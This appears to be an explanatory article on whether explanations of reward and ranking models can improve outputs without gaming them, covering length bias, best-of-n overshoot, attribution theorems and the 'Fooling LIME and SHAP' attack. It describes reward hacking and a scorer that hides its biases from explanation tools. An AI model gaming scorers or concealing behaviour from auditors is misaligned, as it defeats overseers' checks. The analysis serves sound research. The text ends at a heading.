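# Can post-hoc explanations of reward or ranking models be used to improve outputs without gaming them?

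## Scorers, explanations, and the difference between improving and gaming

A scorer is a learned model that gives an output a number or a rank. Reward models score language model responses, such as chatbot answers and summaries, while ranking models order documents, such as web pages, for a search query. In both cases the score stands in for the output's true quality, which is slower and more expensive to measure. True quality might mean that a reader finds an answer helpful or that its arithmetic is correct. Researchers estimate it with human judges, correctness checks, or a stronger scorer not used elsewhere in the experiment.

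Modern scorers are large neural networks that output scores without reasons. A post-hoc explanation describes a trained scorer's behaviour without changing the scorer. It might show that a reward model gives higher scores to bulleted lists, or that a ranking model's score for a page depends on a handful of words. People can use such an explanation to choose among drafts or revise one. The revision may make the text better for its readers, or it may only raise the score.

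### Reward models and ranking models

Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), sets out the usual recipe for a reward model. The raw material is pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person (or another model) preferred. The recipe borrows the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which assigns each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and puts the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing $p_i = e^{r_i}$ turns strengths into unbounded scores:

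$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Developers take a language model and add a small linear layer that converts its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number $r$. Training then lowers the Bradley-Terry loss, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

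If the two responses score the same, the loss is 0.69. A two-point lead for the chosen response lowers it to 0.13, and a two-point lead for the rejected one raises it to 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. For this reason, *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains comparisons between two responses, since the meaning of a reward is unclear outside a comparison.

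The loss contains no term for why the judge preferred a response, so rewarding any feature that is more common in chosen responses will lower it, whether or not that feature influenced the choice. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked at 2,500 pairs from the training data of several open reward models. Where only one response used list formatting, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time. A scorer with no other information about those pairs would minimise its loss by giving lists a bonus of $\log(0.655/0.345)$, or about 0.64 points. Scorers learn to reward length in the same way. Raters often find complex answers hard to evaluate and take length as a sign of thoroughness, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). A scorer quirk is a feature that a scorer rewards although it does not raise true quality.

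A ranking model takes a query and a set of documents, typically gives each document a relevance score, and sorts the documents by score. In *Explainable Information Retrieval*, Anand, Lyu and colleagues (2022) give the example of the query "can you do yoga from a chair". The top five results all score between 9.29 and 9.37. A buying guide to yoga ball chairs ranks fourth with 9.31, just ahead of a page of chair poses for seniors that would answer the question. The guide contains the right words but serves a different need.

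### How scores act on outputs

The simplest way to use a scorer is best-of-n. A language model draws $n$ candidate responses to a prompt, the scorer rates them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The model itself is unchanged. When no single response is very probable, a response that outscores a fraction $F$ of the model's outputs becomes $nF^{n-1}$ times as likely as before, a special case of a formula in Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*. At $n=16$, a median response becomes about 0.0005 times as likely and the highest-scoring responses become 16 times as likely. The same paper shows that on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, the winning score rises with $n$ while accuracy peaks and then falls. Best-of-n can still be optimal if the aim is to win pairwise comparisons. Sriraman and Block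 (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove this for a properly tuned version, under minimal conditions on the two models.

Editing and search change the output itself. A person or program revises a draft, scores it again and keeps the revision if the score rises. Search can also begin before the output is complete, because some reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning and a program can use those scores to drop low-scoring branches early.

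Reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the outputs. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an update shifts the parameters $\theta$ in proportion to $\Psi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The gradient is the direction that makes answer $y$ more likely, and $\Psi$ measures how well the answer did. A penalty usually keeps the model close to a frozen copy of its starting version. The model can learn to produce more of whatever the scorer over-rewards. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on a reward with a length bias, and its average answer on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A variant that rescales the reward to curb length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers of 1,178 tokens, so the gain evidently did not require longer answers.

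Direct optimisation uses the score itself to guide selection, search or training. In explanation-guided search, a writer or program chooses or edits outputs based on the features that, according to an explanation, the scorer rewards.

### Forms of explanation

Many post-hoc explanations are attributions, which are weights on tokens or features. A simple way to get them is to delete one word at a time and record how far the score drops. Anand and colleagues draw an invented heat map for the chair-yoga query, in which "chair" is the query word that matters for the first document, while "you", "yoga" and "chair" all matter for the second. They also report a real test of this kind by Qiao and colleagues, which found that the scores of a ranker built from the language model BERT depended on only a few tokens per document, often words that also appeared in the query.

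A counterfactual rewrite changes one feature of an output and keeps the rest as similar as possible. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which a reward model chooses between two pieces of school exam advice. When they rewrite the preferred answer to be vague, its score falls but stays above the other answer's, whereas rewriting it to encourage cheating reverses the preference. Together, the results show which of these changes is enough to reverse the model's preference.

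Explanations can also be plain sentences about what a scorer favours. Bharadwaj and colleagues work with five of these, including "over-preference for verbose responses" and a bias toward list formatting. They illustrate each with a short answer about exercise and a rewritten version of it.

The last common form is the local surrogate, a simple model, usually linear, fitted to imitate the scorer on variations of one output. Its weights serve as the explanation. Singh and Anand's search system EXS does this for rankers. It treats the top few documents for a query as relevant and the rest as irrelevant, fits a surrogate to those labels, and shows the user which words count in a document's favour. For the buying guide above, it might well list "yoga" and "chair" first.

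### Improvement and gaming

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) made answers to GSM8K problems longer without adding content. They had a language model attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct solution, averaging about 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging about 184. They then prompted the same model to make the correct solution more verbose, which took it to about 477 words. Both correct versions give the same final answer, so a scorer without a length bias should prefer each of them to the incorrect solution equally often.

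None of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested passed. The model with the oldest design, built on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance at telling the short correct solution from the incorrect one, but it picked the correct solution at a high rate once that solution was padded. Several newer models preferred short incorrect answers to long correct ones. Fein and colleagues trace this to training data that developers had curated against verbosity.

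An edit that turns $y$ into $y'$ is gaming if the score rises, $s(y') > s(y)$, but true quality does not, $q(y') \le q(y)$. It is an improvement if $q(y') > q(y)$, whether or not the score rises as much. If quality means a correct solution, padding for the DeBERTa model is gaming. For the newer models, the same padding lowers the score, but trimming a wordy solution raises it. Trimming is gaming if only correctness counts, but an improvement if the reader's time also counts. Applying these definitions therefore requires deciding what the scorer was supposed to measure.

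Length alone doesn't show whether an answer was improved or gamed. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) lengthened answers with irrelevant text, repetition, or relevant new evidence. Irrelevant text and repetition barely changed the paper's measure of progress, while new evidence raised it substantially. The measure is not a reward model, but it shows that padding and content can be scored differently. Padding an answer without adding content is also harder than it looks. Bharadwaj and colleagues' verbose rewrite of the exercise answer mentions thirty minutes a day and falling cortisol, neither of which is in the short version, so a judge might have had a reason to prefer it.

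Research on strategic classification, which studies how people adapt to the rules used to judge them, treats the distinction between improving and gaming as causal. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines gaming as adaptation that changes the prediction but not the target, and improvement as adaptation that raises the target. In its example, a hiring filter counts open-source contributions. Applicants who contribute more to pass the filter improve if contributing makes them better engineers. If good engineers just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions help applicants pass without making them more skilled. Length in preference data looks like the second case, because thorough answers tend to be long but adding words does not make an answer thorough.

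Rewarding a non-causal feature does not always invite gaming. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample in which the rule scores only a by-product of the target, yet people still improve, because changing the by-product together with a real cause takes less effort than changing the by-product alone. Similarly, a scorer that rewards length could still lead writers to give better answers if they find it easier to add a missing step than to pad.

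*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) assumes that the observed relation between features and quality still holds after people change their features, so manipulation and improvement can both occur under the same rule. The analyst therefore doesn't have to sort features into causal and non-causal, which would take considerable domain knowledge. But when length is a feature, padding breaks the assumed relation because it adds length without adding quality.

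### Three separate questions

An explanation is faithful to a scorer to the extent that it predicts what the scorer does when the output changes. Testing this requires the scorer but no human judge. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) tests it directly. The paper explains a learned reward function with pairs of behaviours and their rewards, such as a car that drives straight and gets 4 and one that swerves and gets 2. It then trains a small network on such pairs, as a stand-in for a human reader, and checks whether the network can predict the rewards of behaviour it has not seen. In a simulated burning building, the explanations brought the network's predictions closer to the reward function, but the predictions still did not match it fully.

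Probing a scorer alone can't show whether it is faithful to true quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues had people judge the same rewrites that they gave to reward models and to language models acting as judges. Across five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. A strong model preference can still match what people prefer. The models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, so reward models disagreed with people least on that feature, in roughly 15% of cases.

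The judge used to measure true quality can have the same flaw as the scorer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that Dubois and colleagues controlled for length in AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark in which a language model judges answers. This raised the benchmark's agreement with human votes on a public comparison site from 0.94 to 0.98. An experiment that uses such a judge to measure true quality may count some padding as improvement.

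An explanation can be faithful to the model and still do harm, because acting on it may not raise true quality. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, imagine a hospital that screens visitors with a model that predicts Covid infection partly from symptoms. A counterfactual explanation may recommend cough drops, which would stop the cough and change the prediction but leave the visitor infected. They argue that an explanation meant for contesting a decision should be true to the model, while advice on what to change should be true to the underlying process. Making the model rely less on symptoms is an alternative, but it would reduce accuracy because symptoms are highly predictive. Much the same holds for scorers that rely on length.

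The answers do not determine one another. If the scorer has a quirk, a more faithful explanation makes it easier to exploit, although a careful editor could use the same explanation to decide what to discount. A scorer that agrees well with people on ordinary outputs may also stop agreeing once someone edits outputs to raise their scores. König and colleagues make this point about predictive models in general, which nobody trains to stay accurate after people act on them.

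### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Mathematical results can show when following a local surrogate's weights raises the score, and how far score and quality can diverge as selection gets stricter. These results hold under stated assumptions that a real scorer may not meet.

Researchers can test an explanation in the laboratory by altering outputs and checking whether the scores change as the explanation predicts. These tests can establish whether the explanation is faithful for a given scorer and kind of output, but they provide evidence about quality only if people or a correctness check also judge the altered outputs.

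Steering experiments, in which someone uses an explanation to select or edit outputs, address the third question directly. How much they show depends largely on whether the judge is independent of the scorer and whether the experiment includes a direct-optimisation arm for comparison. Where the scorer's preferences are known beforehand, researchers can exploit them deliberately and measure how much an output's score can rise without the output improving. The result is closer to a worst case than to a prediction of what an honest editor would do.

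Evidence from competing writers and deployed rankers covers people with something to gain, over months or years, on systems that no experimenter controls. It can show that writers adapt and in what direction, but measures of true quality are scarce in these settings. Finally, researchers can use what an explanation reveals to remove a quirk from the scorer or to check the winning output for robustness, by testing whether its high score survives changes that should not matter or agrees with an independent judge. Such studies can establish whether an explanation is more useful for checking scores than for raising them.

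## What the mathematics says about local explanations

Someone who uses attributions to edit an answer relies on them being faithful to the scorer. LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, both fit a local surrogate model to the scorer, and several theorems limit what an editor can infer from the surrogate's weights.

### How LIME builds a surrogate

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) treats the scorer as a black box and needs only inputs and scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* For a text, it works in five steps:

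1. Represent the text as a list of ones, one for each distinct word. Changing a one to a zero deletes that word.
2. Draw $N$ altered copies. For each copy, pick at random how many words to keep, and then which ones.
3. Run the scorer on every copy.
4. Weight each copy $z$ by its closeness to the original $x$, using $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. Here $D$ is a distance (cosine distance for text) and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
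5. Fit a sparse linear model. Lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, selects $K$ words, and least squares then sets their weights.

Together the steps approximate the solution of one minimisation problem:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the scorer, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that produces copy $z$, and $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ is the surrogate. The penalty $\Omega$ is infinite for any surrogate with more than $K$ non-zero weights. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fits the same kind of surrogate to a reward model by masking the tokens of a response.

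The closeness weights make the explanation local, but the neighbourhood is still wide. LIME draws the number of kept words uniformly, so about half of its copies lack more than half of the text. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful sparse linear model if the scorer is highly non-linear even close to $x$. They suggest measuring the surrogate's fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user, but this checks the fit only on copies with words deleted.

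Word deletion also limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images as retro, which the presence or absence of image patches cannot explain. A scorer that rewards an argument's order or overall tone would be similarly hard to explain with word weights.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For explanations, the players are an output's features and the winnings are its score. Switch the features on one at a time in some order and credit each with the change in score when it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

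$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are on. Suppose a scorer gives one point to an answer that contains both a claim and a source for it, and zero otherwise. Whichever is added second raises the score by one point, so averaging over both orders gives each a credit of 0.5. Deleting either one from the finished answer would lower the score by the full point.

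Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. A SHAP explanation has the additive form

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

with $M$ features and a base score $\phi_0$. To switch a feature off, SHAP treats its value as unknown and averages the score over the values it might take. In practice, implementations usually fill the gap with values from a set of reference outputs, such as the training data.

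Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values give this additive form three properties. *Local accuracy* requires the base score and the weights to add up to the output's actual score. *Missingness* gives a feature absent from the output a weight of zero. *Consistency* means that if the scorer changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its weight does not fall. The result holds only for a fixed $v$, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice of $v$ remains open and affects the weights.

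SHAP can also find its weights by regression, as LIME does, with a different rule for weighting the copies. A copy that keeps $k$ of the $M$ features gets the weight

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

This weight is infinite when $k=0$ or $k=M$, which forces the surrogate to match the scorer exactly at the reference and at the output itself. For values of $k$ in between, the surrogate is a weighted best fit. Local accuracy therefore guarantees that the surrogate's feature weights account for the current output's score, but it does not constrain the score of an edited version.

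### A toy scorer

Consider a scorer with three features:

$$R = 2c + 0.5\,\min(l, 6) + s$$

Correctness $c$ runs from 0 to 1, $l$ is the length in hundreds of words, and $s$ is 1 for a confident style and 0 for a plain one. The score increases with length up to 600 words, and any words after that don't change it.

A plain, half-correct answer of 300 words has $c=0.5$, $l=3$ and $s=0$, and scores $1 + 1.5 + 0 = 2.5$. Around this answer the local weights are 2 for correctness, 0.5 for each hundred words and 1 for confidence. The surrogate is

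$$g = 2.5 + 2(c - 0.5) + 0.5(l - 3) + s$$

and it matches the scorer exactly for any answer of up to 600 words. If the editor extends the answer to 1,000 words, the surrogate predicts 6.0, but the scorer gives 4.0. The weight on length was correct at 300 words, and the error comes entirely from the last 400 words, which earn nothing.

Even within the surrogate's range, following it can be a poor way to improve the answer. Making the answer fully correct adds 1.0 to the score, while padding it to 600 words adds 1.5. If true quality is correctness, an editor who uses the explanation to choose the larger gain games the scorer, even though the explanation is faithful.

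An answer's SHAP weights depend on the reference. Since $R$ is a sum of separate terms, each feature's weight is the value of its term in the answer minus its value in the reference.

| Reference answer | Base score | Correctness | Length | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty: $c=0$, $l=0$, $s=0$ | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Long and confident: $c=0.5$, $l=9$, $s=1$ | 5 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | 2.5 |

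Both rows satisfy local accuracy. With the empty reference, confidence has a weight of zero, although adding it would raise the score by 1. With the long reference, correctness has a weight of zero, although it has the steepest slope of the three. These weights compare the answer with a reference, but an editor wants to know how changing the answer would affect its score.

### The impossibility theorems

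*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) addresses how much an editor can infer about a change from such weights, for a large family of methods. In the paper, a method is *complete* if its weights sum to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, where $X$ is a random reference output. It is *linear* if, whenever a scorer is a sum of one-feature terms, each feature gets the weight its term would get alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the scorer's gradients along a path from a reference to the output, but LIME does not.

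In this set-up, the user wants to know how the score behaves when one feature moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value, for example whether the score rises or falls as the feature increases. The user sees only the weights and answers "rises" or "falls", perhaps with some randomness. *Specificity* is the lowest probability, over all scorers whose score rises, that the user answers "rises". *Sensitivity* is defined the same way for "falls".

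The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some reference outputs lie outside the range that the question covers.
- The class of possible scorers is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks built from the common ReLU unit can do this at modest size.

Under these assumptions, every complete and linear method and every rule for reading its weights satisfies

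$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignored the weights and tossed a coin would achieve equality.

The proof constructs two scorers that behave differently but receive the same weight. Suppose length enters the score through its own term $h(l)$. By linearity, the length weight depends only on $h$, and completeness then fixes it at $h(l) - \mathbb{E}[h(L)]$, where $L$ is the length of a random reference output. Changing the slope of $h$ outside a range around the current length changes $\mathbb{E}[h(L)]$, which can move the weight to any chosen value without affecting the score of any nearby edit.

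We can do this for one scorer that rises near $l$ and one that falls, until their weights are equal. Any rule for reading the weights must then output "falls" with the same probability $p$ for both scorers, so its specificity is at most $1-p$ and its sensitivity is at most $p$.

The toy scorer has a partner of this kind. With the 900-word reference, the toy scorer's length weight at 300 words is −1.5. The partner has a different length term, which falls by 0.5 per hundred words up to 400 words and then rises by 0.4 per hundred. This term also equals 1.5 at 300 words and 3 at 900 words, so the partner's weight is also −1.5. Going from 300 to 400 words raises the toy score by 0.5 and lowers the partner's by 0.5.

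A positive SHAP weight therefore does not guarantee that an editor can raise the score by adding more of a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that SHAP weights do not reliably show whether the score responds to a feature at all, so someone checking a scorer for quirks cannot conclude from a weight of zero that the scorer ignores the feature.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often the weights mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues first examine this using a simple family, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $n \ge 2$ and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x=1$ the slope is $na - 1$. If the reference values average zero, the attribution is $a(1 - \mathbb{E}[X^n]) - 1$. The slope and the attribution have opposite signs when $a$ lies between $1/n$ and $1/(1-\mathbb{E}[X^n])$. If $\mathbb{E}[X^n]$ is between 0.5 and 1, that interval contains all values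 from 0.5 to 2, so the sign is wrong for at least 28% of these functions.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (credit applications, for example) and three of images. One task was to infer from the weights whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, over a tenth of the feature's range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were near chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The experiments did not include text.

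The theorem's proof covers continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete features with more than a few values, which in text would include length or a graded measure of confidence. A word that is either present or absent has only two values, so neither the proof nor the expected extension covers it. If the scorer adds up a separate contribution from each word, a word's SHAP weight, measured against a reference without that word, equals the score lost by deleting it. When words interact, as the claim and its source did, the weight averages the word's effect over contexts that may never occur in the edited answer.

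### No free lunch

LIME is neither complete nor linear, so the impossibility theorem does not cover it. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove a limit that does in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* They show that LIME, SHAP, gradients and five other methods all solve the same problem:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\ \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $x_0$ is the output, $\xi$ is a random perturbation of it drawn from a neighbourhood $Z$, and $\ell$ measures how far the simple model $g$ is from the scorer $f$. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. LIME and SHAP switch off random sets of features, while occlusion switches off one feature at a time. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input and averages the gradients.

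Let $d(f,G)$ be the smallest worst-case loss over all inputs that any simple model in $G$ can achieve when approximating $f$. By the no-free-lunch theorem, any explanation $g^*$, however well it fits its own neighbourhood, has a maximum loss of at least $d(f,G)$ on some other neighbourhood.

The proof takes the input where $g^*$ is furthest from $f$ and defines a new neighbourhood as the straight line from $x_0$ to that input. The maximum loss on this line is the worst loss of $g^*$ over all inputs, and by definition no member of $G$ has a worst loss below $d(f,G)$. The proof requires no assumptions about the form of the scorer or its inputs.

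For the toy scorer, $0.75 + 0.25l$ is the straight line that approximates $0.5\min(l,6)$ with the smallest worst-case error over lengths from 0 to 1,200 words. It is off by 0.75 at 0, 600 and 1,200 words, so $d = 0.75$ in absolute error. The local surrogate's line, $0.5l$, is exact up to 600 words but off by 3 at 1,200. The flatter line is off by only 0.25 at 1,000 words, but it predicts half the true gain from adding 100 words to a 300-word answer.

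An editor should therefore prefer an explanation whose perturbations resemble the edits under consideration. In an experiment by Han and colleagues, the choice of test largely determined which explanation method looked more faithful. They explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy, then changed the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction moved. LIME, SHAP and similar methods identified unimportant features best when the researchers set those features to zero, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when the researchers added noise.

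Han and colleagues also point out that, for continuous features, LIME and SHAP give weights on the scale of the gradient multiplied by the feature's value, rather than of the gradient alone. In the toy example, the weight on length would be $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. An editor who read this as the gain per hundred words would expect three times the real gain.

### What escapes the theorems

Neither theorem applies if the scorer belongs to the same class as the surrogate. A linear scorer has $d = 0$, and its weights remain accurate at any distance if the editor uses the right units. Modern reward and ranking models are not linear, but weaker restrictions on the scorer also help.

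*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) compares classes of functions by how much an explanation narrows them down. If the scorer could be any polynomial, knowing its value and gradient at one output rules out very little. Some polynomial matches both and still takes any chosen values at any finite number of other outputs. If the scorer's gradient is bounded and changes smoothly, the explanation is informative. Suppose the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. Then moving a distance $\lambda$ in a direction $u$ of unit length raises the score by at least

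$$\lambda\, \nabla f(x_0)^\top u - \frac{\beta}{2}\lambda^2$$

The gain is certain if the slope $\nabla f(x_0)^\top u$ is positive and $\lambda$ is less than twice the slope divided by $\beta$. The toy scorer has no finite $\beta$, because its slope drops abruptly at 600 words. An editor would need to know $\beta$ for the real scorer, but large neural networks do not come with a known $\beta$.

Very small changes are another exception, though changes to text are rarely that small. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for a sufficiently small change, the plain gradient always reveals whether the score is sensitive to a feature. Under their assumptions, SHAP and Integrated Gradients still do no better than guessing, because their weights depend on distant reference outputs.

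A more practical escape is to query the scorer directly. Suppose the score can change by at most $L$ per unit of a feature, and the user wants to know whether it moves by $\varepsilon$ or more anywhere within a distance $\delta$. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that tries $n$ random values and never raises a false alarm. It detects a real effect with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

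With $L=1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries give a 92% chance of detection for one feature. For ten features that might act in combination, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection chance above 90% requires about 20,000 queries, and the number required grows exponentially with the number of features.

An editor considering one revision can check it with a single query. Scoring the 1,000-word version of the toy answer, for example, shows that it gets 4.0 instead of 6.0. But checking every candidate this way turns explanation-guided search into direct optimisation of the score.

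Direct search can also beat LIME at finding the words that matter. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) introduces several search methods and compares them with LIME on text classifiers in its supplement. The aim was to find a few words that preserve the classifier's prediction on their own, or whose removal changes it most. On short film-review sentences, with 1,000 runs of the classifier for each method, the best search nearly matched an exhaustive search, while LIME fell about three to four percentage points short. With 250 runs for each search, the search methods did better in 15 of 24 comparisons across datasets and LIME did better in 8.

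Grouping features can help when they matter only in combination. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one-weight-per-feature attributions fail even for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues requires a rich class of scorers. The paper also proves a positive result for attributions that give weights to groups. A single weight of 1 on the claim together with its source would correctly describe the earlier two-part scorer, and an editor could see from it that neither should be cut.

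### Sampling noise

LIME and sampled versions of SHAP add their own error, because each run draws different perturbed copies of the input and produces different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty in fitting LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives distant copies little weight. Han and colleagues are less confident because, to their knowledge, LIME implementations do not check the surrogate model on held-out copies, so it can overfit when there are few copies.

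As a rough calculation, suppose LIME makes copies of a short text, keeping each word with probability one half, and weights all copies equally. Suppose also that the part of the score the linear model can't fit has a standard deviation of 0.5. Each word's weight then has a standard error of about $2 \times 0.5/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ copies, or 0.1 for 100 copies. If two words would have weights of 0.15 and 0.10 with unlimited sampling, LIME would put them in the wrong order about 36% of the time with 100 copies and about 13% of the time with 1,000.

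More copies reduce this noise but require more calls to the scorer. They don't reduce the surrogate's other errors, because the weights converge to the best linear fit to copies with words deleted, even if that fit is poor. Koo and colleagues therefore treat their token weights as uncertain estimates and learn from trial runs how much to rely on them.

### Broken text and misleading scorers

Deleting words from a sentence often produces text that nobody would write. "Take the tablets with food, not on an empty stomach" might become "take with not empty". Developers train reward models on complete responses, so training doesn't determine how they should score fragments. An explanation built from fragments may describe how the model scores broken text, even though the editor plans to replace one fluent answer with another.

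*The Out-of-Distribution Problem* argues that altered inputs should resemble the model's training data. Its supplement lists several ways to hide a word, including replacing it with a special mask token, a zero vector, or plausible words sampled from a language model. Sampling was more than ten times slower than the other methods. The alternative is to train the model on both complete inputs and inputs with hidden words, which lowered accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points on average. But this produces a new scorer, so explanations of it are not post-hoc explanations of the original.

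The gap between real and altered inputs also gives a dishonest developer room to hide a scorer's preferences. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They started with a biased classifier $f$ that used only race or only gender to make its predictions, and with a harmless classifier $\psi$ that ignored both. They then combined them:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

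Slack and colleagues trained a standard random forest of 100 decision trees to distinguish real records from the kind of altered copies that LIME and SHAP generate. The task is easy because the altered copies look different from the real records even when the data are reduced to two dimensions and plotted. The researchers tested the combined model on criminal-risk, community-crime and credit data. It made biased decisions about real people, yet they report that off-the-shelf LIME and SHAP did not flag the sensitive attribute as important for any test case.

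A reward model could hide a preference for padding in the same way. It would apply the toy formula to complete answers and score any answer with missing words on correctness alone. LIME would then give length and confidence no weight, and a buyer who trusted the explanation would not learn that both affect the scores of complete answers. Later work, including *SHLIME* (2025), tries to counter the attack.

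Explanations based on counterfactual rewrites are harder to fool in this way, because a fluent rewrite looks like a real answer and the hidden scorer has to score it as one. A padded version and a short version of the same answer would then get different scores. The defence weakens if the developer can recognise the rewrites, for instance because one language model wrote them all in a characteristic style.

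## What the mathematics says about optimising a score or its explanation

An editor who does not trust an explanation can optimise the score directly. Best-of-n is the easiest form of direct optimisation to analyse, because its effect on true quality depends on one curve, the average quality of outputs at each score.

### Why best-of-n can overshoot

Take all the outputs that a language model might produce for a prompt and rank them by score. Let $u$ be an output's place in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. By the best-of-n formula given earlier, the winner of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, so its average place is $n/(n+1)$. If $m(u)$ is the average true quality of outputs at place $u$, the expected quality of the winner is

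$$f(n) = \int_0^1 m(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

Drawing more candidates always moves the winner up the ranking. Whether it also gets better depends on the shape of $m$ near the top.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use an invented curve as an illustration. Quality is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, scaled so that its maximum is 1. It rises with the score up to the 92nd percentile and then drops to zero at the very top. The integral has a simple solution, $f(n) \approx 34\,n/\big((n+12)(n+13)\big)$, which gives these values:

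| Candidates drawn | Winner's average place in the score ranking | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

Khalaf and colleagues attribute the overshoot to the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. A short argument shows that some version of the curse affects any selection by score. Let $a$ be the candidate with the highest score $R$ and $b$ the candidate with the highest true quality $T$. Then $R(a) \ge R(b)$ and $T(a) \le T(b)$, so

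$$R(a) - T(a) \ge R(b) - T(b)$$

The winner's score overstates its quality by at least as much as the best candidate's score does.

But the curse alone does not make quality fall. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. As $n$ grows, the winner's score exceeds its quality by a wider margin, but a higher score still means higher quality on average, so $f(n)$ keeps rising. It can fall only if higher scores go with lower quality somewhere near the top of the ranking. Padding could cause this, because once an answer contains everything the reader needs, extra words may be the main remaining way to raise its score.

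### The theorem and its limits

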